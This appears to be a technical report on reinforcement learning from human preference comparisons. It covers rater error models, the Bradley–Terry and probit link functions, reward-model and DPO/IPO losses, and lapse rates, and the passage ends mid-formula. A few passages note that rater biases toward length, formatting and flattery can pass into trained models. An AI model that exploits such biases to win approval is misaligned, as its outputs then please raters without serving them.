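# Learning from human preference comparisons: how accurate human judgements are assumed to be, and what their errors do to trained models

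## How are models trained on human comparisons?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of the models' outputs. Developers of language models use it for qualities that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as whether an explanation is clear or a reply is kind. Each judgement is usually a comparison, in which a person, called a rater, sees two outputs for the same prompt and says which is better. A developer collects many thousands of comparisons and trains a model to produce the kind of outputs that raters prefer.

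Raters sometimes pick the worse output because they hurry, miss a factual error, or like a confident tone. The developer sees only their answers, so to turn those answers into a training signal, the developer must assume how often people pick the better output and how much that depends on the difference in quality. The standard training formula contains such an assumption, even if the developer hasn't thought about it. If the assumption is wrong, or if the raters' mistakes all favor the same kind of output, the model may learn something the raters never wanted.

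In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs this way. Contractors watched pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and typically answered within three to five seconds. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach new behaviours such as a backflip, which is awkward to specify in code. Researchers then applied the method to language models, and it became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022.

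Human comparisons are now one training signal among several. Developers rely heavily on automatic checks of the answer for mathematics and programming, as Lambert (2026) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Language models also supply many of the comparisons that once only people could. The exact balance between human and AI comparisons in the latest models is not public. According to Lambert, the leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

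### From two poems to a trained model

In February 2025, Lambert gave two models the prompt "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish." One wrote rhyming couplets about a goldfish who says she will find new joys every day. The other wrote a looser poem that plays on the old belief that goldfish have three seconds of memory, so each circuit of the bowl feels new. A person then has to choose between the two poems, though neither is wrong.

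In training, both poems normally come from the model being trained or a close relative of it, because a model learns more from comparisons of its own kind of output. The developer samples the model twice on the same prompt and, because sampling is random, gets two different poems. The rater reads both and chooses one of the answers the interface allows. Some interfaces offer five points, from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle. In early work on its Claude models, Anthropic used eight points with no tie, then reduced each answer to A or B before training. Christiano and colleagues let raters call two clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or impossible to compare, which excluded the pair from the data.

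One choice between two goldfish poems provides little information, and the model will rarely write either poem again, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, on all the comparisons. The reward model usually starts as a copy of the language model, altered to output a single number, the score, instead of predicting the next word. The score for output y to prompt x is written r(x, y). Training adjusts the reward model until the outputs that raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. It uses a logistic formula, explained in the next section, to turn the difference between two scores into the probability that one output is preferred. If raters mostly chose poems that scan, the reward model learns to give higher scores to poems that scan, including poems no rater has seen. Only the differences between scores affect the predictions, so adding 100 to the score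 of every goldfish poem would change none of them.

The last step trains the policy, which is the model that writes the poems. The policy responds to prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method later models followed, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 to train the policy. In this last step the reward model scores every response in place of the human raters, so the policy also learns any errors the reward model learned from their mistakes.

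### The objective and its solution

A policy trained on the score alone tends to drift towards outputs that score highly and read badly, because the reward model is only an approximation of what raters want. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For each prompt x, the policy π should maximise

average of r(x, y) over the policy's outputs − β · KL(π ‖ π_start)

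KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average of log(π(y | x) / π_start(y | x)) over outputs sampled from the policy. It is zero when the policy and the starting model assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to outputs that the starting model rarely produced. The number β sets the strength of the KL penalty.

The problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_start(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

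Here exp(z) is e raised to the power z, and Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Rearranging the objective for one prompt gives β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*.

The ideal policy π* multiplies the starting model's probability for each output by exp(score/β), then rescales. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either goldfish poem, and the reward model scores the couplets one point higher. With β = 1, the trained policy is 2.7 times as likely to write the couplets as the other poem. With β = 0.5 the factor is 7.4, and with β = 0.1 it is about 22,000. If rater error raises the couplets' score by a point, their odds relative to the other poem are too high by the same factor,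 so a weaker penalty (a smaller β) magnifies the effect of rater error. Real training only approximates π*, because computing Z(x) would require summing over every possible output, which is infeasible.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a 2023 method covered in the next section, rearranges this solution to train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. A developer can also leave the policy unchanged and use best-of-n selection, in which the model writes n outputs to a prompt and the user gets the one with the highest score from the reward model.

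### Why developers ask for comparisons and not ratings

Training on marks out of ten for each poem instead would be difficult, because raters' marks would have to be both sensitive and consistent. If a slightly better poem gets the same 7 as the last one, training won't push the policy towards slight improvements. But the same poem should also get the same mark on different days, and from a rater who has just read ten bad ones. The finer the distinctions a rater tries to record, the harder they are to repeat. Most people also have no absolute sense of how good a goldfish poem is. Whether a poem deserves a 7 depends on what else the model could have written, and that changes as the model improves.

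Subtracting one mark from the other increases the error, because the difference contains the errors in both marks. Suppose the two poems deserve 6.0 and 6.2, and each mark has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point. The error in the difference then has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, seven times the real gap, so the better poem gets the higher mark only 56% of the time.

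A rater who sees both poems together can attend directly to the difference between them, and her general feelings about goldfish poems affect both equally. The hope, which is not guaranteed to hold, is that the error in a comparison depends on how far apart the outputs are, and much less on how good or bad they both are. Scoring two poems in one sitting has part of the same benefit, since a harsh mood lowers both scores.

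Comparisons also lose information, because "B is better" does not record whether B is slightly or far better. For the reward model, the size of the difference has to be estimated from how often outputs like B win. Some developers keep ratings as extra information, and others build comparisons from ratings. The UltraFeedback dataset, for example, pairs a highly rated output with a lower-rated one. If comparisons form a circle, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, no set of scores fits them all. Developers can still train on them as a game between two proposals, an approach covered later in the discussion of disagreement.

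The size of comparisons' practical advantage over ratings is less clear than the argument for it. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people "in some domains". In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators judged aesthetic quality using both methods. Their average rating ranged from 2.30 for the strictest annotator to 3.65 for the most generous, and their share of extreme ratings (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. A reward model trained on such pooled ratings would partly learn who did the rating. The rank correlation between each annotator and the group consensus was 0.777 to 0.923 with comparisons and 0.714 to 0.870 with ratings. Rank correlation ignores generosity and strictness, so this more modest gain is roughly the advantage that remains without differences in rating style. Annotators also differed in how they made comparisons, since some never declared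 a tie and one declared ties in about a quarter of pairs.

Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *Elo-Evolve*, found that ranking outputs by absolute scores was about 4.5 times as noisy as comparing them directly. The judge was a language model, Qwen3-14B-Instruct. Human experts had marked 1,086 pieces of creative writing from 1 to 5. The model then marked each piece five times and, separately, compared pairs of pieces. Its marks barely rose with the experts', increasing by an average of 0.028 for each extra expert point. Dividing the scatter in the model's marks by that slope gives an effective noise of 35.65, on a scale whose ends are four points apart. For direct comparisons of pieces one expert point apart, the noise was 7.85.

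The ratio of 4.5 reflects a small difference in accuracy. A noise of 7.85 means that the model picked the experts' favourite 55.1% of the time, while a noise of 35.65 corresponds to about 51% under the same assumption of normally distributed error. Both are close to the 50% expected by chance. The ratio also depends on a slope so close to zero that a small change in the slope would change the ratio greatly. At a gap of four expert points, where Zhao and colleagues had only 53 pairs, the comparison noise rose to 25.53 and the advantage shrank to a factor of 1.4. The direction of the result fits the case for comparisons, but 4.5 is not an estimate for human raters.

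### What counts as a mistake

Calling a comparison mistaken requires some standard for "better". For the goldfish poems, the natural standard is what the rater would choose after reading both carefully and taking time to think. If she skims, she may choose differently. For a summary of a medical trial, an expert's choice may be the better standard, and Zhao and colleagues used experts' choices as the standard even for creative writing. Some outputs can be checked against fact. A program can be run against its tests, and if the prompt asks for every sentence to begin with the letter g, a few lines of code can check which output complied.

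A rater who picks a fluent but incorrect solution to a maths problem may have reported her preference accurately, even though her choice is wrong when judged by factual correctness. Lambert points out that a model can also learn from a well-judged choice among outputs that are all wrong.

Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which a rater picks the better output, by whichever standard the researcher has adopted. The agreement rate is the share in which two raters give the same answer. Agreement is much easier to measure because it needs no standard, but it can be higher or lower than accuracy. Two raters who are each right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, agree on only 68% of comparisons (0.8² + 0.2²). Two raters who always pick the longer output agree on every comparison, however often the shorter one is better.

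The raters who are right 80% of the time make random errors, which are independent of each other and favour no kind of output. Combining the judgements of several raters reduces these errors, and a majority vote among three such raters is right about 90% of the time. The raters who always pick the longer output make a systematic error, which many people make in the same direction, so adding more raters with the same habit doesn't correct it. Lambert lists length, formatting and flattery among the biases that can pass from comparisons into trained models.

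Raters can also disagree without anyone being mistaken. One may want a goldfish poem for a small child and another a witty one, so they choose different poems. Such differences in preference lower the agreement rate just as random error does. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert lists whether disagreement is noise or signal as an open question.

Raters who often disagree on individual prompts can still agree on which model is better overall. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), three senior team leads each judged the same 450 comparisons without knowing which model wrote each response. Their agreement on individual prompts was low, even though they were responsible for putting the framework they were judging against into practice. They may still have had similar overall preferences between the models. For example, if two raters each prefer model B on 60%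 of prompts and their choices are independent, they agree on only 52% of prompts, but both conclude that B is better.

Showing a rater the same comparison twice helps distinguish these cases. If she contradicts herself, the cause is probably random error. If she and a colleague disagree and both stick to their answers, either one of them is making a systematic error or they want different things, and counting answers can't show which.

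## How is a choice between two outputs turned into a probability?

The usual formula comes from psychology. In 1927 L. L. Thurstone proposed a model of how people compare qualities that have no physical unit, such as the strength of an opinion. In his model, each thing being compared makes an impression that varies randomly from one occasion to the next, and the person picks whichever thing made the stronger impression at the time.

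Applied to two goldfish poems, A and B, with true scores r_A and r_B, the impressions are r_A + e_A and r_B + e_B, where e_A and e_B are random errors. The rater picks A when

r_A + e_A > r_B + e_B, which is the same as e_B − e_A < Δ

Here Δ is the quality gap, r_A − r_B. The probability that she picks A is therefore the probability that the difference between the two errors is smaller than Δ. To calculate it, a researcher has to assume a distribution for the errors. That distribution determines the link function, which is the formula that turns a score difference into a probability.

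### Normal noise and Gumbel noise

Thurstone assumed normally distributed errors. If the two errors are independent and each has standard deviation s, their difference has standard deviation s√2, and

P(A beats B) = Φ(Δ / (s√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Statisticians call this the probit curve. It gives the 56% in the earlier example of two poems that deserve marks of 6.0 and 6.2, with an error of one point in each. It also shows how much a rater could gain from reading both poems together. If her mood affects both impressions, so that the two errors have a correlation of 0.9, most of the error cancels in the difference and her accuracy rises from 56% to 67%.

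The logistic curve follows from a different assumption, the Gumbel distribution, which engineers use for extremes such as a river's highest level in a year. It is lopsided, with a longer tail on the high side. If an error e has the standard Gumbel distribution, then exp(−e) behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at a constant rate of one. Adding the score r to the error changes the waiting time to exp(−r − e), which belongs to an event with rate exp(r). A stronger impression means a shorter wait, so the rater's choice is like a race between two random events with rates exp(r_A) and exp(r_B). A's event comes first with a probability equal to its share of the total rate:

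P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)) = σ(Δ)

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In their version, each item has a positive strength, and its chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of both items' strengths. Writing each strength as exp(r) gives the formula above.

Suppose three poems have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Under Bradley–Terry, the first beats the second in σ(1) = 73% of comparisons, the second beats the third equally often, and the first beats the third in σ(2) = 88%. The odds are 2.72 to 1 for each of the first two pairs and 2.72 × 2.72 = 7.4 to 1 for the last. Because odds multiply along a chain in this way, any two of the three win rates determine the third.

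If the noise were normal and also gave 73% for neighbours, it would give 89% for the extremes. A researcher would need roughly 4,000 comparisons of the extreme pair to tell 88% from 89% with reasonable confidence, even if she knew the neighbours' win rate exactly. The two curves differ more at larger gaps, where normal noise makes mistakes much rarer.

### The same formula from choice and from physics

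In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce reached the same formula without assuming noisy impressions. Under his choice axiom, the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. Each option then has a fixed positive value, and people choose it with probability proportional to that value. If the value is exp(r), the choice between two options follows Bradley–Terry.

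Luce's version also covers choices among more than two outputs. A rater who picks the best of the three poems would choose them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, which keeps the odds between the first two at 2.7 to 1. If she then picks the better of the remaining two, she has ranked all three, and applying the same rule to both picks gives the Plackett–Luce model of rankings. The axiom fails when options are near-copies of each other. Suppose raters split evenly between the couplets and the looser poem, and someone adds a second set of couplets that differs by one comma. The axiom predicts that each will get a third of the choices, but the looser poem would probably keep about half.

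Researchers in reinforcement learning usually call a person who chooses this way "Boltzmann-rational". The name comes from physics, where the Boltzmann distribution makes a state's probability fall exponentially with its energy. They add a rationality parameter, k:

P(A beats B) = σ(kΔ)

At k = 0 the rater chooses at random. As k grows she picks the better output more often, and with infinite k she always does. At a quality gap of 1, her accuracy is 62% with k = 0.5, 73% with k = 1 and 99.3% with k = 5. If k is interpreted as describing the noise in her impressions, multiplying k by ten divides that noise by ten.

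These derivations all describe one person whose answer varies. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) instead defines the probability as the share of people who would choose A. Then 73% could mean that 27% of people consistently want the other poem. The formula does not distinguish this from a single rater who errs 27% of the time.

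### The reward model's loss

A developer who has raters' answers and no scores uses the model in reverse, looking for the scores that make the recorded answers most probable. For a comparison in which the rater chose output y_w (the winner) over y_l (the loser), the reward model's loss is

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Training minimises the average of this loss over all comparisons. If the reward model scores both outputs the same, it gives each a 50% chance of winning, and the loss is 0.69. The loss is 0.13 if it scores the winner 2 points higher and 2.13 if it scores the loser 2 points higher.

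Each comparison pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down. The size of the push is the probability the reward model gave to the opposite answer, so it is 0.12 if the model had scored the winner 2 points higher than the loser and 0.88 if it had scored it 2 points lower. If 73 out of 100 raters choose poem A over poem B, 73 answers widen A's lead and 27 narrow it. These pushes balance when the model predicts a 73% chance that a rater chooses A, which corresponds to a score difference of 1. The reward model therefore learns how large the difference is from raters who only said which poem they preferred.

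People rarely compare the same two outputs 100 times, so the reward model estimates the gap from how often they preferred poems like A to poems like B across the whole dataset.

### Training the policy without a reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can skip the reward model. They rearranged the previous section's formula for the ideal policy π* so that it gives the score in terms of the policy:

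r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_start(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Computing Z(x) is infeasible, but Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. Replacing the unknown π* with the policy π being trained, and putting the result into the reward model's loss, gives the DPO loss:

−log σ( β log(π(y_w | x) / π_start(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_start(y_l | x)) )

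The log-ratio, multiplied by β, now serves as an implicit score. An output's implicit score is high if the policy has become more likely to write it than the starting model was. At the start of training the two models are identical, so every implicit score is zero and the predicted probability for every comparison is 50%. If β = 0.1 and training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the prediction rises only to 53%. To reach 73%, the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's has to grow by a factor of 22,000, the same factor that a one-point score difference produced in the ideal policy with this β.

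Each DPO update makes the chosen output more likely and the rejected one less likely, with more weight on comparisons where the rejected output currently has the higher implicit score. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate. With the weighting, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than standard RLHF, and matched or improved on it in summarisation and single-turn dialogue, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO also doesn't require sampling new outputs during training.

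DPO keeps the assumption about raters, because the σ in its loss comes from Bradley–Terry. Azar and colleagues proved that DPO and standard RLHF have the same ideal policy if the reward model's loss has a minimum, even when people's real choices do not follow Bradley–Terry. Switching from one method to the other therefore does not correct a wrongly assumed link function.

### What comparisons cannot reveal

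Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes no prediction. Rafailov and colleagues showed that it doesn't change the best policy either, so it does no harm in training, and developers often shift the scores so that their average is zero. But because the constant can differ between prompts, scores for different prompts are not comparable. A goldfish poem with a score of 3 is not necessarily a better answer to its prompt than an explanation of tax law with a score of 1.

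In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out what can be learned from comparisons in tasks with a sequence of steps, such as controlling a robot. In such tasks, the zero point can in principle be recovered if raters also compare single steps of behaviour with no behaviour at all. Raters of chatbot replies don't make those comparisons.

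Comparisons also can't separate k from the scale of the scores, since σ(kΔ) depends only on the product of k and the score gap Δ. A win rate of 88% could come from a gap of 2 and a rater with k = 1, or from a gap of 1 and a rater with k = 2. The standard loss fixes k at 1, so the fitted scores are in units of the raters' noise.

The choice of units affects the policy through β. If two poems have a true gap of 1 and careful raters with k = 2 judge them, the reward model learns a gap of 2. With β = 1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the better poem by 7.4, compared with 2.7 for raters with k = 1. A developer who hires more careful raters and keeps β the same will therefore get a policy further from the starting model. If several raters judge the same outputs, the data can show that one has twice the k of another, but the overall scale is still arbitrary.

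### Why mistakes carry information

If three poems have scores of 2, 1 and 0, a rater who never errs always picks the higher-scoring poem in a pair. She would make the same choices if the scores were 100, 1 and 0, so her choices show the order of the poems but not the distances between their scores. Those distances matter because a policy produces a random mixture of outputs, and they affect its average score. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, a policy that always writes the middle poem averages 1, as does a policy that writes the best and worst poems half the time each. With scores of 100, 1 and 0, the first policy still averages 1, but the second averages 50.

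Skalse and colleagues proved that comparisons with Boltzmann noise leave less ambiguity about the scores than noiseless ones, because the error rate depends on the gap between two outputs' scores, so the gap can be estimated from it. Their proof assumes unlimited data and exactly this form of noise. If a rater instead answered a tenth of all comparisons wrongly, whatever the gap, the answers would reveal only the order of the scores.

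Some noise is therefore better than none for measuring a gap, but too much makes the estimate imprecise. The table shows a true gap of 1 judged 100 times by raters whose k is known. The last column is the approximate standard error of the estimated gap.

| k | Accuracy at a gap of 1 | Standard error after 100 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.15 |
| 10 | 99.995% | almost certainly no mistakes, so no upper limit on the gap |

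The most informative rater errs in about one of every twelve comparisons. The best k is 2.4 only for a gap of 1. For a gap of 0.1 it would be 24, so no single rater is the most informative for every pair.

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for choosing which rater to ask. The study simulated 21 raters with values of k from 0 to 4, who compared restaurants described by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they were vegan-friendly. Before each of 100 questions, the program calculated which rater's answer would most improve its estimate of how much each feature mattered. This worked better than always using the most accurate rater, choosing a rater at random, or always using one with k = 1. Early on, the program mostly selected raters with high k, whose answers quickly showed which restaurant was better. Later it selected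 less accurate raters, whose mistakes showed how much better that restaurant was. None of the raters had a systematic bias, and the program was given every rater's k in advance. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that a real system may not have this information.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found a similar effect for other departures from rationality. They simulated people acting in small decision problems, and an observer who tried to infer each person's goals from their actions. The simulated people were short-sighted, over-optimistic, prone to random choices or irrational in other ways. In one set of 20 random environments, every kind of irrationality except one had some setting at which the observer, given enough observations, could infer the goals better than from perfectly rational people.

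Their driving example shows why. A simulated driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two cars however much she values speed, so watching her reveals almost nothing about her goals. A driver who plans only three steps ahead leaves the road to overtake if she values speed enough, and merges otherwise. Watching this second driver gave the observer about half the information needed to identify her goals from four possibilities.

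The advantage depends on knowing how the person errs. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, an observer that treated a systematically biased person as Boltzmann-rational sometimes drew worse inferences than if it had ignored her behaviour. In many cases, it did better by assuming the right kind of bias, even at the wrong strength. Because the actions were simulated, the size of the effect may not carry over to people comparing texts. But the standard loss for reward models also treats every rater as Boltzmann-rational, with k = 1, even one who always picks the longer output.

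### When the answers are unanimous

If every rater chooses A over B, no finite score difference minimizes the loss −log σ(r_A − r_B). The loss is 0.0067 at a difference of 5 and 0.000045 at 10, and it keeps falling as the difference grows.

Answers are often unanimous even when raters are noisy, because each pair gets so few of them. A pair with only one answer is always unanimous, and if 80% of people would choose A, three raters all choose A about half the time (0.8³ = 51%).

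Azar and colleagues worked out how this affects the policy. The ideal policy multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(gap/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. If the gap is infinite, the odds are infinite too, and the policy never writes B, however strong the penalty. A finite gap lets the penalty have some effect, but less as people's choices between A and B become more one-sided.

They argue that standard RLHF avoids the worst of this by accident. Developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits and assigns finite scores where an exact fit to the data would require infinite ones. This keeps the policy closer to the starting model. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model to underfit, although a developer can still stop training early.

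Azar and colleagues traced the problem to the quantity that both methods maximise. When Bradley–Terry holds, RLHF and DPO reward an output for the log-odds of beating other outputs. In log-odds, raising a win rate from 50% to 73% counts exactly as much as raising it from 99% to 99.6%, and reaching 100% counts infinitely. Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), maximises the win rate itself, minus the KL penalty. A win rate can't exceed 1, so the penalty always has some effect. For each comparison, the IPO loss is

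( log(π(y_w | x) / π(y_l | x)) − log(π_start(y_w | x) / π_start(y_l | x)) − 1/(2β) )²

The target for the change in log-odds is 1/(2β). The loss rises if the policy moves past this target, whereas the DPO loss would keep falling.

Suppose the starting model writes A and B equally often and β = 1. If 73% of raters choose A, the ideal policy writes A 73% of the time under DPO and 56% under IPO. If all raters choose A, it writes A 100% of the time under DPO and 62% under IPO. Lowering β to 0.1 with unanimous raters raises the IPO figure to 99.3% and leaves the DPO figure at 100%.

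Azar and colleagues tested the argument by training tiny policies with three possible outputs on three comparisons, in which A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. DPO put all the probability on A at every penalty strength they tried, while IPO stayed near the starting policy when the penalty was strong. These results confirm the mathematics. They left language models to later work, so the experiment doesn't show how much the problem matters in a large network, where each comparison also affects thousands of other outputs.

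IPO has another weakness. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO, like DPO, controls the ratio between the probabilities of the two outputs in a comparison but not the probability of either one. If the starting model writes each of two poems 10% of the time, training could cut the winner to 1% and the loser to 0.01%. The ratio would then favour the winner, but about 19% of the model's outputs would have shifted to something else, possibly a kind of poem that no rater has seen.

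*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) goes further and questions the KL penalty itself. It argues that even when preferences follow Bradley–Terry, methods that rely on this penalty can exploit errors in what they have learned from limited data, and so need more comparisons than necessary. It proposes a different penalty, based on the chi-squared divergence.

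## What accuracy curves do researchers assume?

An accuracy curve gives the probability that a rater picks the better output, as a function of the quality gap Δ. Researchers build one into the training loss as an assumption about real raters, and they use one in simulations to generate artificial answers when asking people would be too slow or expensive. The two curves can differ within a single project. Christiano and colleagues used a simulated rater that never made a mistake in many of their experiments, while their loss allowed for one answer in ten being random.

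The table compares five common curves, with k = 1 for the logistic ones.

| Curve | Accuracy | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2 | Gap of 5 | Very large gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect oracle | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Constant 20% flip rate | 1 − ε | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Logistic | σ(Δ) | 73% | 88% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Probit | Φ(Δ/1.7) | 72% | 88% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Logistic with a 10% lapse rate | 0.9σ(Δ) + 0.05 | 71% | 84% | 94.4% | 95% |

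### Perfect raters, constant errors and smooth curves

A perfect oracle is a program that looks up the true scores and always picks the higher one. It suits tasks such as Atari games, where the points are known but hidden from the program learning to play. Christiano and colleagues compared the oracle's answers with those of paid contractors. On simulated robots, the human answers were between half as useful as the oracle's and equally useful. On most of the Atari games, they did about as well as the same number of oracle answers or slightly worse, and often matched the results from 40% fewer oracle answers.

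An oracle also responds to differences that a person would miss. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, used one for most of their experiments. In the driving game Enduro, points accumulate continuously with speed, so the oracle picked a winner even when two nearly identical clips differed by only one point. The reward model failed to predict many of these choices, and its loss stayed at more than four times the lowest possible value. It still learned to recognise important events such as crashes, and the program trained on it played well.

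A constant flip rate reverses each correct answer with probability ε. The rater is then as likely to prefer gibberish to a good poem as to misjudge two poems of nearly equal quality. This is implausible but convenient, because a researcher can reverse a random fifth of the labels in any existing dataset without knowing how good the outputs are. According to *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), earlier research on making training robust to errors assumed a fixed rate of this kind. If the original raters picked the better output with probability p, the accuracy of the labels after the flips is (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). For p = 88% and ε = 20%, this is 73%.

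Training losses usually use the logistic curve σ(kΔ) with k fixed at 1. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, also used k = 1 for one of its simulated raters. Its Δ is the difference between two clips' total rewards, so the rater's accuracy depends on the length of the clips and the units of the reward as well as on k. If one clip is better by 0.1 at every step, this rater picks it 52% of the time when the clips last one step and 99.3% when they last 50.

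Zhao and colleagues assumed Thurstone's probit curve for their language-model judge. If the gap is divided by 1.7, the probit curve almost matches the logistic one up to a gap of 2. At a gap of 5, a rater who follows this rescaled probit curve makes about a quarter as many mistakes as one who follows the logistic curve.

### The 10% lapse assumption

Under the logistic and probit curves, mistakes all but disappear once the gap is large enough. Christiano and colleagues objected that human raters have "a constant probability of making an error", however extreme the gap. A contractor who judges a pair of clips every few seconds may sometimes press the wrong key, even when one robot is walking and the other is on its back. They therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers uniformly at random. Half of the random answers are right by luck, so the error floor is 5%:

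P(A beats B) = 0.9 · σ(Δ) + 0.05

For any lapse rate λ, the formula is (1 − λ)σ(Δ) + λ/2. Flipping a logistic rater's answers with probability λ/2 gives the same probabilities, so comparisons alone can't distinguish a rater who lapses 10% of the time from one whose answers are recorded backwards 5% of the time.

The lapse term limits the damage from a single wrong label. Suppose the reward model scores the walking robot 10 points above the fallen one, but the recorded answer prefers the fallen one. The loss for this answer is −log σ(−10), or about 10, under the plain logistic curve, and about 20 under the probit curve. Adding lapses to the logistic curve reduces the loss to −log(0.05 + 0.9σ(−10)), or about 3. The loss can't go higher than that for any wrong answer, because the formula always includes a 5% chance of one.

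Allowing for lapses changes the effect on the scores even more than it changes the loss. In the plain logistic model, the wrong answer pushes the two scores together with a strength of almost 1, the maximum possible, compared with 0.0008 in the model with lapses. With lapses, contradictory answers have the most influence when the reward model predicts a gap of about 1.5, and less at larger gaps. A surprising answer to an easy question therefore has little effect on the reward model, because it can be explained as a slip.

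If the true gap is 10 and contractors choose wrongly in 5 of every 100 comparisons, the plain logistic loss is lowest at a gap of 2.9, where the predicted accuracy is 95%. With a lapse term, the reward model can keep the gap at 10. But the lapse term distorts the fit when raters are more reliable than it allows. If 97 of 100 raters choose A, the plain logistic model fits a gap of 3.5. The model with the lapse term can't predict more than 95%, so its best fit is an infinite gap, as it would be if the raters were unanimous.

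Christiano and colleagues list the lapse term among several changes that had helped in early experiments. Their published ablations, which remove or change one part of the method at a time, don't test it, so how much it helps is unknown. Ibarz and colleagues kept the same formula to prevent the reward model from overfitting to wrong answers. They observed mistake rates of 5% to 10% in their human-labelled experiments. These rates are consistent with an error floor of 5% but don't confirm it, because they include errors on close pairs.

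The standard loss for language models and the DPO loss both omit the constant error rate, and Xu and colleagues still present them this way. Lee and colleagues also omitted it from the loss they gave for B-Pref, even though one of the two methods they tested was a new implementation of Christiano and colleagues' method. For two goldfish poems with a gap of 1, the omission changes the predicted accuracy by only two percentage points. The difference is larger for pairs such as a correct answer and obvious nonsense, where one careless click counts as strong evidence in a plain logistic model. The discussion of corrections for mistaken comparisons covers some variants of DPO that have restored a constant error rate.

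### Lapse rates in psychophysics

Psychophysicists study how perception depends on physical stimuli, and they routinely fit curves with an error floor. In a typical experiment, a person sees two lights and says which is brighter. *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* gives the usual formula for the share of correct answers at stimulus strength x:

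γ + (1 − γ − δ) · F(x)

F is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, often the cumulative normal. The guess rate γ is the accuracy of someone who perceives nothing useful, which is 50% when there are two options. δ is the error rate that remains however strong the stimulus is. Psychophysicists usually write δ as λ and call it the lapse rate, but in a two-option task it is the error floor, which this report writes as λ/2. With γ = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and F = 2σ(Δ) − 1, the formula gives exactly Christiano and colleagues' curve.

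Shajarisales, Spirtes and Zhang (2020), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying The Annotation Process*, adopt this formula to model which examples an expert chooses to label. They attribute lapses to events such as a sneeze or a failure of memory. They also call "guessing rate" a bit of a misnomer because, according to some theories, people never truly guess.

A floor of 5% is fairly high by the standards of simple perceptual tasks. *Accumulation of Inertial Sensory Information in the Perception of Whole Body Yaw*, in which people compared the strength of rotations of their own bodies, allowed the floor to vary only between 0 and 5%. In *Psychophysics with children*, most participants made no errors in 16 catch trials, which are easy questions that test attention. Most of the others made one or two errors, which the researchers counted as lapse rates of 12.5% and 25%.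 These are double the error rates, to allow for lapses in which the participant guessed correctly. Reading two long answers from a chatbot is a very different task, so these figures can't settle what the floor should be for text.

Low sensitivity can also cause errors on the easiest stimuli in an experiment, so *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* counts as lapses only the errors that would remain however strong the stimulus became. A logistic rater with no lapses still errs 4.7% of the time at a gap of 3. To find an error floor in comparison data, a researcher would have to test increasingly large gaps and see whether the error rate stops falling.

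The floor may also depend on how much the person has to gain from a correct answer. Zhang (2025), in *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, derives S-shaped curves from the assumption that attention is costly. Let t be the stimulus, such as the difference in brightness between the right and left lights, and p(t) the probability of answering "right". The person chooses the whole curve p to maximise

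average of u(t)p(t) − c · average of p′(t)² / (p(t)(1 − p(t)))

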